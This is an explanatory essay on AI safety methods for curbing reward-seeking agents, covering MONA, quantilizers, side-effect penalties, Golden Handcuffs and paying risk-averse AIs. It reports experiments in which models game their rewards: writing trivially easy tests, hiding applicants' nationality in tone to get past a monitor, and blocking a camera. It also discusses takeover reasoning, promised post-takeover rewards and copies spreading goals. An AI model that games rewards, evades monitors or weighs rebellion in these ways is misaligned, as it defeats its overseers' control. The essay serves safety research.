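In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to turn a written request into test cases and then write a program that passed them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers found this pattern in ten training runs of each kind, although they had first told the model to act like a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

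The second experiment used loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalties but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, for example, and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

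The third was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in two boxes instead of one. The standard version lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps can reduce its score by no more than 0.5 points, while the second box adds a full point. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA didn't.

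Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the score that a fixed copy of the model earned when it used that text to make the decision. The model went back to hiding nationality in the text's tone because this helped the copy score well, even though training still optimised only one step. An overseer who waits to see how well an action works before approving it can therefore undo much of the protection.

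Asking better-informed judges can cause the same problem. If the overseer set up a prediction market on how well each application would score, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

### When a program gives the approval

In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy they already knew to be good, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this approval with programs that had learned from examples to recognise good behaviour. One program estimated the chance that an action was intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was cheating, and the agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second.

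| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. The third comes from Heath's own experiments, which mostly ran each version once and used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With more training, it might become safe and useful, or the cheating might return.

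### Quick opportunities and careless approval

MONA does not protect against cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected test cases and printed the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

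Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies similar reasoning to takeover by a reward-seeker whose episode contains only a few actions. The number of actions matters more than the elapsed time. A program that acts once a second takes 3,600 actions in an hour, and at least a hundred agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within an hour.

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. Redwood Research expects some reward-seekers to make blatant attempts to rescue a failing episode, since they can't benefit from waiting and may not care whether anyone catches them afterwards. This helps developers, who would probably see misconduct while the agents were still too weak to do much damage.

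MONA also depends on the overseer's understanding. If the owner approves anything that sounds technical, the robot can learn to propose technical-sounding work. If she believed that controlling the building's power supply would help with the cleaning, MONA would train the robot to seek that control. The method removes the incentive for long schemes that the overseer doesn't understand, but it can't correct an overseer who likes bad plans. Letting the agent explain its proposals would help an honest overseer judge them, though Farquhar and colleagues note that it could make single-step cheating more likely.

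MONA has an advantage over simply adding a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that discovers it can send ransomware by email. A scanner detects the malicious code. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, so training does not reinforce the trick, even if the overseer never thought of it.

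### Agents that come to care about later

A short horizon in training, like a cap on reward, doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals have the same limit. A cleaning robot that was scheming to gain power next year but cleaned well in the meantime would earn the same ratings as one that cared only about tonight. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating, but that an agent may still cheat for reasons of its own.

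Redwood Research worries that a reward-seeker's goals could change during use. If developers have stopped training it, there may be no reward left to seek, and a capable agent that noticed this might reconsider what it wants. Only one copy would have to settle on an ambitious long-term goal, because it could then try to spread that goal through shared memory files or messages. An agent that cares only about its current reward has less reason to defend or spread its goal, so the long-term goal might replace it. The Hugging Face agents show that copies can influence one another through channels nobody approved, though those agents spread methods for passing a test rather than a long-term goal.

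Even an agent that cares only about its reward for the current episode might respond to promises about the future, because someone could change that reward later. A person or another AI could promise to go back after a takeover and give the maximum reward to every agent that had helped. Redwood Research finds such promises believable if the takeover looks likely to succeed, because keeping them would require almost nothing of the new rulers.

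Suppose an intruder offers to replace tonight's rating with a 1 if the household robot lets him in, and the robot expects a 0 if he fails. The robot with the satisfied owner expects 0.95 for cleaning, so it should refuse unless the chance that he succeeds and keeps his word is above 95%. The robot whose owner approves on 40% of days should accept if that chance is above 40%. The short horizon doesn't protect either robot, because both count the replacement as tonight's rating.

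Redwood Research thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that nobody would have to make the promise. An agent might guess that whoever ends up in power will reward past helpers, and act on that guess. One proposed defence is to train copies of an agent in situations that look identical, with rewards designed by different people, and to use only the copy that the developers rewarded. The agent would then learn that it doesn't get used if it responds to anyone else's rewards. This might teach the agent to ignore outsiders, but the agent would have to distinguish the developers' rewards from an intruder's imitation of them.

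A fixed cutoff time would help more. If the robot cared only about the number in its memory at nine o'clock tonight, nobody could influence it by offering to correct that number next year. But if nobody ever changes a rating after nine, training doesn't determine whether the robot cares about the number at nine or the number after any later corrections.

### The price of short horizons

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use it as an example of what MONA would probably give up, since an overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the reward is imperfect, a baffling move may be either brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar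 and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but thought it might be worth using, despite what it gives up, where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

Designers can compromise by letting training look a few steps ahead. In the grid experiment, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera. This was still true when the researchers added a lot of random error to the approval, though the agent then had to look further ahead to perform well. The researchers could find the right range because they already knew what the cheat was and how many steps it took, but nobody has a list of the cheats available to a household robot with an internet connection, so nobody can measure how many steps they take.

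A short horizon is a greater drawback for jobs that take weeks. A manager can check each room of a house separately, but the early steps of a research project may make sense only once the project has succeeded. Redwood Research suggests giving reward-seekers smaller assignments, such as improving one part of a training process with a small share of the budget, instead of telling one agent to advance AI as far as it can. Redwood compares the likely loss of coordination to bureaucracy in human organisations.

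Developers might be able to divide at least one kind of long task, forecasting, into shorter ones. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* considers a model that cares only about results it will see soon. Such a model has little reason to try hard when asked what will happen in five years. Developers could ask it each year to predict the answer it will give the following year, and reward it when that answer arrives. Only the last forecast would be scored against the actual event. The method shortens the wait for each reward, but the model could still earn reward by influencing next year's answer, so the rewards would depend on outcomes in the way MONA is designed to avoid.

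Developers are training agents for longer tasks. A single reward at the end of a long task is hard to learn from because the agent almost never receives it. An agent that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts. *h1* (2025) describes a training method that uses a short horizon only at first. It starts with short problems and gradually lengthens them, so that success at each length makes reward more common at the next. In a simplified mathematical model, this needs exponentially fewer examples than starting with the full length.

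*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, identifies feedback on individual steps as a central problem for the same reason. Developers therefore have a commercial motive to build part of what MONA requires. But several automatic methods score a step using what happened after it, which MONA's approval cannot use.

The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's time horizons for successive models. These rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

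Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow about tenfold in a year. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. Cheating makes such figures uncertain, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

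These estimates don't measure how far ahead an agent looks. A MONA agent could in principle complete a week's work one approved step at a time, and an agent that finishes its task in a minute may have a goal that takes years to achieve. But the longer the task, the more steps people have to understand and approve, and the more tempting it becomes to reward only the finished result. Redwood Research thinks AI companies might accept the inefficiency of giving agents smaller tasks if they saw enough serious misconduct from agents given ambitious ones.

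## Limits on how hard the agent optimises

Capping the household robot's reward or shortening its horizon changes which plan is worth most to it, but the robot still looks for the best plan. If forging tonight's rating is worth 0.951 points and honest cleaning is worth 0.95, a robot that compares every possible plan will forge the rating.

Designers can instead leave the reward unchanged and restrict the search. Suppose the robot has ten million possible plans for the day, and the one with the highest expected reward is a forgery. If the robot compares all the plans, it will choose the forgery. If it draws a hundred at random and picks the best of those, it has only a one in 100,000 chance of considering the forgery, and it may still find a decent way to clean the house.

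### The case for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation whatever its developers reward. Their argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train a model on a measure that only approximates it.
2. Training doesn't fully achieve even that measure, because models have limited size, data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best possible parameters.
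3. There is therefore always a gap between what developers want and what the model does.
4. Strong optimisation can make the gap so large that further improvement on the measure makes the real result worse.
5. Nobody can locate that point in advance, so developers should stop well short of it.

The fourth step relies on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, in which the measured score is the true value of the result plus an error. Very high scores mostly indicate very good results if extreme values are more common in the true value than in the error, and mostly indicate errors if the reverse holds. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues consider the second, harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems.

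Capping the score doesn't rule out the harmful case. The owner's rating can't exceed 1, but the robot can do unlimited harm that she never sees, which lowers G without lowering M.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to think that testing won't reveal how much optimisation is dangerous. It describes four ways a measure can fail, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The last is manipulation by an adversary, who has reason to wait until testing is over.

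Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They report no experiments. Their argument is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but it gives developers no way to measure that margin or decide where to stop. Unless developers can locate the danger point, they can't be sure that a particular limit falls short of it. A limit on training could also make the model worse at harmless work.

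### Drawing from what a trusted person might do

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, has a limit that designers can state as a number. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, describes an agent that picks at random from the top few per cent of actions that a trusted source might take. The source could be a careful human cleaner. If D(a) is the probability that the cleaner would take action a, the robot chooses like this:

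1. It ranks the actions by expected reward.
2. It keeps the best ones, starting from the top, until their probabilities under D add up to q.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to D.

The probabilities of the kept actions have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each becomes D(a)/q. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action gets less.) All other actions get zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then:

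Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted cleaner's. The table applies this bound to a harmful act that the cleaner would commit with a probability of one in a billion.

| q | How the robot behaves | Highest probability of the harmful act |
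|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitates the cleaner | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | Draws from the cleaner's best 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | Draws from the cleaner's best 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.000001 | Draws from the cleaner's best millionth | 1 in 1,000 |

Designers don't need to know which acts are harmful or get the reward right, because the bound holds even if the harmful act has the highest reward. A satisficer that draws from a list of acceptable plans is likely to pick a dangerous one if most of them are dangerous. A quantilizer weights each plan by how likely the cleaner is to choose it, so a million variations on robbing a bank add almost no risk if the cleaner would hardly ever choose any of them.

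Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is the important part of her work. It means that designers who can specify safe behaviour, but know nothing about harm except that it is never negative, might as well use something like a quantilizer.

The table also shows how the method limits the robot's usefulness. If the cleaner would use a brilliant new technique on only one day in a million, the robot needs a q of about a millionth to use it reliably. At that setting, the bound lets harm rise a millionfold.

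### Repeated choices and unsafe sources

The bound applies to a single draw. Suppose breaking into the owner's phone takes five steps, and the cleaner would take each with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. The cleaner would then take all five about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A robot that quantilizes each step separately with q at 0.01 could take each step with probability 1 in 10 and all five with probability 1 in 100,000, which is ten billion times the cleaner's probability.

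Designers can avoid this by having the robot draw a plan for the whole year at once, but the robot then gains much less from choosing. Suppose the cleaner's daily ratings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best 1% of days average about 0.93, but the best 1% of years average only about 0.807, because good and bad days largely cancel out over a year.

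*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy. The method handles small, fully specified problems, but designers still need a source of actions they can trust.

If human cleaners do something harmful on one day in a thousand, a robot with q at 0.01 may do it on one day in ten. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that designers need a source they could draw actions from many times without getting a bad one, and that nobody knows how to write one down. They could train a model to imitate people, but if the model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a harmful act that no person would commit, the quantilizer could raise that to 1 in 100.

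A quantilizer might also build an agent that is not a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI answers that it will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre for the trusted source. This seems a good answer for a household robot, because cleaners rarely write optimising software, but it is a poor one for a programming agent, because human programmers often do.

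### When some rewards are false

Quantilizing can also help when the reward is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. A maximiser would stay in the shower. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If the shower is one of many states on the list, the agent will probably end up somewhere else.

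If ε is the share of states with false rewards, and the designers choose the best threshold, the agent's average loss of true reward per step is at most:

1 − (1 − √ε)²

With 0.1% of states corrupted, this is about 0.06 out of a possible 1. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that honest reward is plentiful. For instance, at least half of the states that might be corrupted must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

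Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but really gave 0, and one, two or four other tiles each had an apparent and true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, with Q-learning as the ordinary reinforcement learner.

| Honest tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
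| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. The quantilizers did much better with two or four honest tiles, but their results varied widely from run to run. With one honest tile and the highest threshold, the quantilizer earned much less than the 0.45 that an even choice between the honest tile and the false one would give.

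The household robot faces the same difficulty if its owner is hard to please. When the owner is satisfied, ordinary cleaning earns 0.95, so plenty of honest plans pass a threshold of 0.9. But if honest work never earns an expected rating above 0.4, only forgeries pass, and choosing at random among the plans that pass still selects a forgery.

### Quantilizing with neural networks

Everitt and colleagues say their agent uses data, memory and computation extremely inefficiently. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried a more practical approach. He ranked recordings of people doing a task and trained neural networks to imitate only the best ones. In one task, the networks controlled a simulated one-legged hopper and the reward was for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving forward without falling. An ordinary reinforcement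 learner leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on all three of Carey's tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopper, and only with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game. Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on how the reward is wrong. If the reward may greatly underrate some actions, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

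These were small networks. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment in a 2026 discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation. But developers of large language models do use related methods, such as generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than N times as likely, so choosing the best of 100 satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

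Another is to penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its earlier behaviour. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that a common form of this penalty belongs to the same mathematical family as quantilizing. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to:

D(a) × e^(s(a)/λ)

Here D is the earlier model, s(a) is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If scores have no upper limit, an answer's probability can rise by any factor. If they lie between 0 and 1, it can rise by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), which is about 148 when λ is 0.2. A cap on reward therefore limits how far this kind of training can change a model. But the earlier model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of fraud and hacking, so designers can't simply trust it.

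### Penalising changes to the world

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of actions. A penalty on side effects needs a standard of comparison instead, which is usually what the world would have been like without the agent's action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d(s; s′)

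The agent's reward is r − β·d(s, s′), where r is the task reward, d is the distance between the state s that the agent has brought about and a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is set correctly, a robot will walk around a vase rather than break it, but will still break eggs when its owner wants an omelette.

One possible distance is whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But the agent can't get back after breaking one vase or a hundred, so it has no reason to stop at one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach every possible state:

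d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states, the sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach x from s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the only things that can change are two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the distance is 0.75.

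Choosing the baseline is harder than it looks. Krakovna and colleagues tried several on small grids with a simple learning agent:

| Baseline | Setting | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | A sushi dish moves along a belt towards a hungry person | Took the dish off the belt, because eating it can't be undone |
| The world if the agent had never acted | A vase moves towards the end of a belt, where it will break | Rescued the vase for the reward, then put it back on the belt |
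| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Both | Avoided both mistakes when the distance was relative reachability |

With the first baseline, the household robot might try to stop its owner eating her dinner. With the second, it might clean the house for tonight's rating and then put the dirt back, if the penalty counted a clean floor as a change. The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty must also include delayed effects, or the robot could turn on a tap and incur no penalty when the sink overflowed an hour later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict what would happen after each action if the agent then did nothing more.

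Relative reachability is less suited to preventing takeover because it penalises losing options but not gaining them, and a robot that controlled the planet could reach many states it couldn't reach before. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, is better suited. It compares how well the agent could do on a range of other goals before and after an action, and penalises changes in either direction. This is close to penalising changes in power as Turner's theorems define it.

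But both measures cover only what the robot itself can do. A separate machine that gathered resources without taking the robot's orders might barely change either measure. Like the penalty for effort, this penalty fails once the robot controls its own memory cell.

Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these mistakes as a bare minimum and don't claim a complete solution. They tested their method on tiny grids, where a program can list every state. In a real house, a large model would have to estimate the distance, and its designers would have to decide which differences mattered. Raising β also makes the agent less useful. If β is too high, the robot won't make the omelette, and under attainable utility preservation it may not even recharge its battery, since that would make it better able to achieve other goals.

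### Making the agent fear unfamiliar plans

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids new kinds of action because it thinks they might lead to disaster. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. The agent still maximises expected reward, but its belief in this penalty makes it cautious.

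Suppose the household robot works this way, with L at 1,000, and has one evening left. Ordinary cleaning will certainly earn 0.95. A new plan will earn 1 if it works, but the robot thinks there is a probability p that it will earn −1,000. The plan is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p, so the robot rejects it when:

p > 0.05/1,001 ≈ 0.00005

A suspicion of one in 20,000 is enough to make the robot reject the plan. If ordinary cleaning earned only 0.4, the robot would reject the plan only when p was above about 0.0006, so here too a badly rated robot accepts more risk.

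This design depends on the upper limit on reward. If the new plan could earn a million points, the robot would accept it despite believing it had a 99.9% chance of getting −1,000. The agent is cautious because it already earns almost as much as it believes possible, so it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

The suspicion arises because the agent, like AIXI, considers every way the world might work that a computer program could describe, and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the robot has never written to its own memory cell. Some programs predict normal rewards until the robot first does so, and a reward of −1,000 from then on. Nothing in the robot's experience contradicts these programs, and they are fairly short because the event is easy to describe. Cohen's earlier argument about tampering relied on an agent being able to test whether its reward came from the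 physical signal with little expected loss of reward. For this agent, the expected loss no longer seems small if the test involves doing something new.

An agent this cautious could miss good strategies that it has never tried, so Ebtekar and Cohen give it one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. A mentor takes over when the best plan the agent can find has a predicted value of −1 or less, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The agent also hands over control at random so that it can learn from what the mentor does, with a probability that falls from 10% at the thousandth step to 1% at the millionth. The mentor only has to know something safe to do, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action.

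Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results:

- **Capability.** The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The expected number of exceptions in the first T steps grows more slowly than T raised to any power above 2/3, so their share shrinks towards zero.
- **Safety.** Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E. There is a constant C such that, if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own planning never triggers E before a mentor has done so.

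Designers don't have to list the dangerous events, because the safety result covers every event that is simple enough. But each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L needed to guard against it, so a catastrophe that takes 100 more bits to describe requires an L about 10³⁰ times as large.

A large L also weakens the capability result. The bound on the agent's shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L at only 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds about 2 × 10²⁰, which would take a robot acting once a second roughly seven trillion years. The robot might learn far sooner, since this is a worst-case guarantee, but the mathematics doesn't show that any single value of L can make it both safe and useful within its lifetime.

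The safety result also depends on the mentors never doing anything dangerous. If one does, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. Because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, it avoids both. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent won't achieve outcomes that require more than human skill and that no mentor can achieve.

No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it, so nobody can train a large model to be this agent. They hope neural networks could approximate it, and call for experiments to test whether the balance between safety and performance is acceptable. Ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't be enough by itself, because the agent never receives the −1,000.

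The agent might also build a successor without these limits, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. If no mentor has ever built another agent and the act is simple to describe, a large enough L should prevent this. That protection disappears once a mentor has built an agent, and a mentor who trains AI systems for a living will have done so.

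## Paying an agent that prefers a small sure reward

Short horizons, quantilizers and penalties restrict how an agent pursues its goals. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make cooperation the best way for an agent to achieve its goals, even if those goals are wrong. A good test case is the household robot that wants as many clean rooms as possible and would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above one in a million.

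Suppose instead that each extra room matters less to the robot than the one before, so that n clean rooms are worth 1 − e^(−n/2) to it. The ten rooms it cleans now are worth 0.993, and the ten million it could have after a takeover are worth almost exactly 1. The robot still wants more rooms, but it now prefers a takeover to cleaning only if the takeover has more than a 99.3% chance of success.

A risk-averse agent prefers a modest sure gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI agents to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Developers would then pay the agents a wage and let them spend it as they liked, subject to some vetting.

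### How much the agent would need

Thornley and MacAskill measure an agent's wealth, w, in dollars. It includes what the agent owns and the present value of what it will be paid later. They want the agent's choices to approximate those of an agent that maximises the average value of this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The coefficient α determines how quickly extra money loses its value. With α at 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.993 and the whole universe is worth 1.

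In their main example, an agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it an enormous sum, W, and failure would leave it with nothing. Humans promise it x dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. The necessary offer follows in four steps:

1. Rebelling is worth 0.5 × u(W), which is almost exactly 0.5.
2. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
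3. Cooperating is therefore better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51.
4. This requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough.

More generally, if p is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning and q is its estimate of the chance of being paid, the offer must satisfy:

x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

W does not appear in this formula because $1,000 already brings the agent's utility close to its maximum. If a successful rebellion would bring in only $1,000, the necessary offer would be $392.95. Raising the prize to the whole universe adds 23 cents. A risk-neutral agent, which values every dollar equally, would want more than 98% of the universe at the same odds.

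The two probabilities have a much larger effect, as the table shows.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Offer needed if α = 0.01 | Offer needed if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | $118,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 99% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a takeover can accept a lower wage than one with a 50% chance if it trusts the people paying it more. In the threshold formula, a wage raises the value of cooperating toward the value of a takeover, but the agent's trust limits how close the two can get.

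If the agent discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an agent that produces 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second, that wage is around 0.1% of what leading developers charge for that much output from their best models. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, both because developers may misjudge the agent and because future AI systems may deserve fair pay. They would also pay each running copy separately, since one copy may not care whether another gets paid.

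### Too little risk aversion and too much

Developers do not have to set α exactly. With α at 0.000001, an agent is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles. It would still refuse the rebellion in the main example for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day of superintelligent work to be worth much more than that. This is plausible for research, but few households would pay a cleaning robot $1,000 a day.

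An agent can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With its risk aversion α at 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 to the agent and stealing 0.09, so it cooperates. With α at 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals. The more risk-averse agent would hardly ever attempt a takeover, but it would steal small amounts whenever that was safer than waiting to be paid.

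An agent that is risk-averse about its own money can still be willing to take risks with other people's. Hedge funds already design bonuses that encourage human traders to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own.

Payment could also discourage an agent from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose a task would help humans but reduce the agent's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. According to Thornley and MacAskill, a risk-neutral agent would want almost 2% of the universe in exchange for doing the task properly, while the agent with α at 0.01 would want $1.99. If nobody can judge the work yet, developers could promise to pay later. At the odds in the main example, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633.

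### Why the payment has to be money

It would be cheaper to pay the agent in points, much as the robot's owner pays it in ratings. Thornley and MacAskill reject this because an agent could care about both points and something else. The robot could be fully satisfied with its ratings and still want unlimited clean rooms.

Money is different because it is useful for almost any goal, so developers can offer it to an agent whose goals they don't know. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, which usually appears in arguments that AI is dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill also conjecture that training an agent to be risk-averse about money will change its final goals. Suppose money always buys clean rooms at the same price. If the robot knows this and chooses sensibly, it can't be risk-averse about money and risk-neutral about clean rooms, so one of the two attitudes has to change.

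This conjecture is important to the whole proposal, and it could be false. The robot might learn to answer cautiously whenever someone offers it a gamble with stated odds, without applying that caution if it saw a chance to seize ten million rooms.

Another worry is that this training makes an agent care about acquiring resources. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an agent with no such interest might be better. But they expect most training to create the interest, because agents need resources for many of their tasks, and they would rather shape it than try to prevent it. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose agent, but the training could give a robot that has learned only good cleaning habits an interest in resources it didn't have before.

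### Why this form of risk aversion

The recommended utility function has a convenient property. If an agent already has w dollars and gains x more, then:

e^(−α(w + x)) = e^(−αw) × e^(−αx)

The agent's existing wealth multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so it cannot change which gamble the agent prefers. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Human investors usually take more risk as they get richer, but this agent does not. Developers can therefore check whether the agent chose correctly without knowing how much it owns or expects to earn.

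An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that would refuse a favourable bet once would also refuse a set of a hundred independent bets of the same kind. Many risk-averse people would refuse the single bet but accept the hundred, because the losses would probably average out. Refusing the whole set matters for AI systems because thousands of copies may face the same choice, and each may consider what would happen if they all gambled.

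Thornley and MacAskill admit that the agent's preferences can still look silly. It would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe. But they expect the agent to keep this preference after reflecting on it, because the preference is consistent and nobody can exploit it by offering the agent a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

### Training an agent to value money this way

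Developers could describe the agent as risk-averse in the document that sets out its intended character, or train it on hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest using real gambles, which they call Resource Lottery Training. The agent might choose between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Training reinforces the choice that the utility function favours, and the developers then run the lottery and let the agent spend its winnings. With α at 0.01, the agent should take this gamble, because an extra dollar is still worth almost as much to it at $10 as at $0. Developers would need larger prizes to teach it much caution.

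Their more ambitious method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, pays the agent during ordinary training. Let A_t be its wealth after step t and r_t its reward at that step. The developers choose each payment so that:

u(A_t) − u(A_(t−1)) = β × γ^(t−1) × r_t

Here γ is the usual discount factor and β is a small positive number that sets the scale of the payments. Adding up all the steps gives:

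u(final wealth) = u(initial wealth) + β × return

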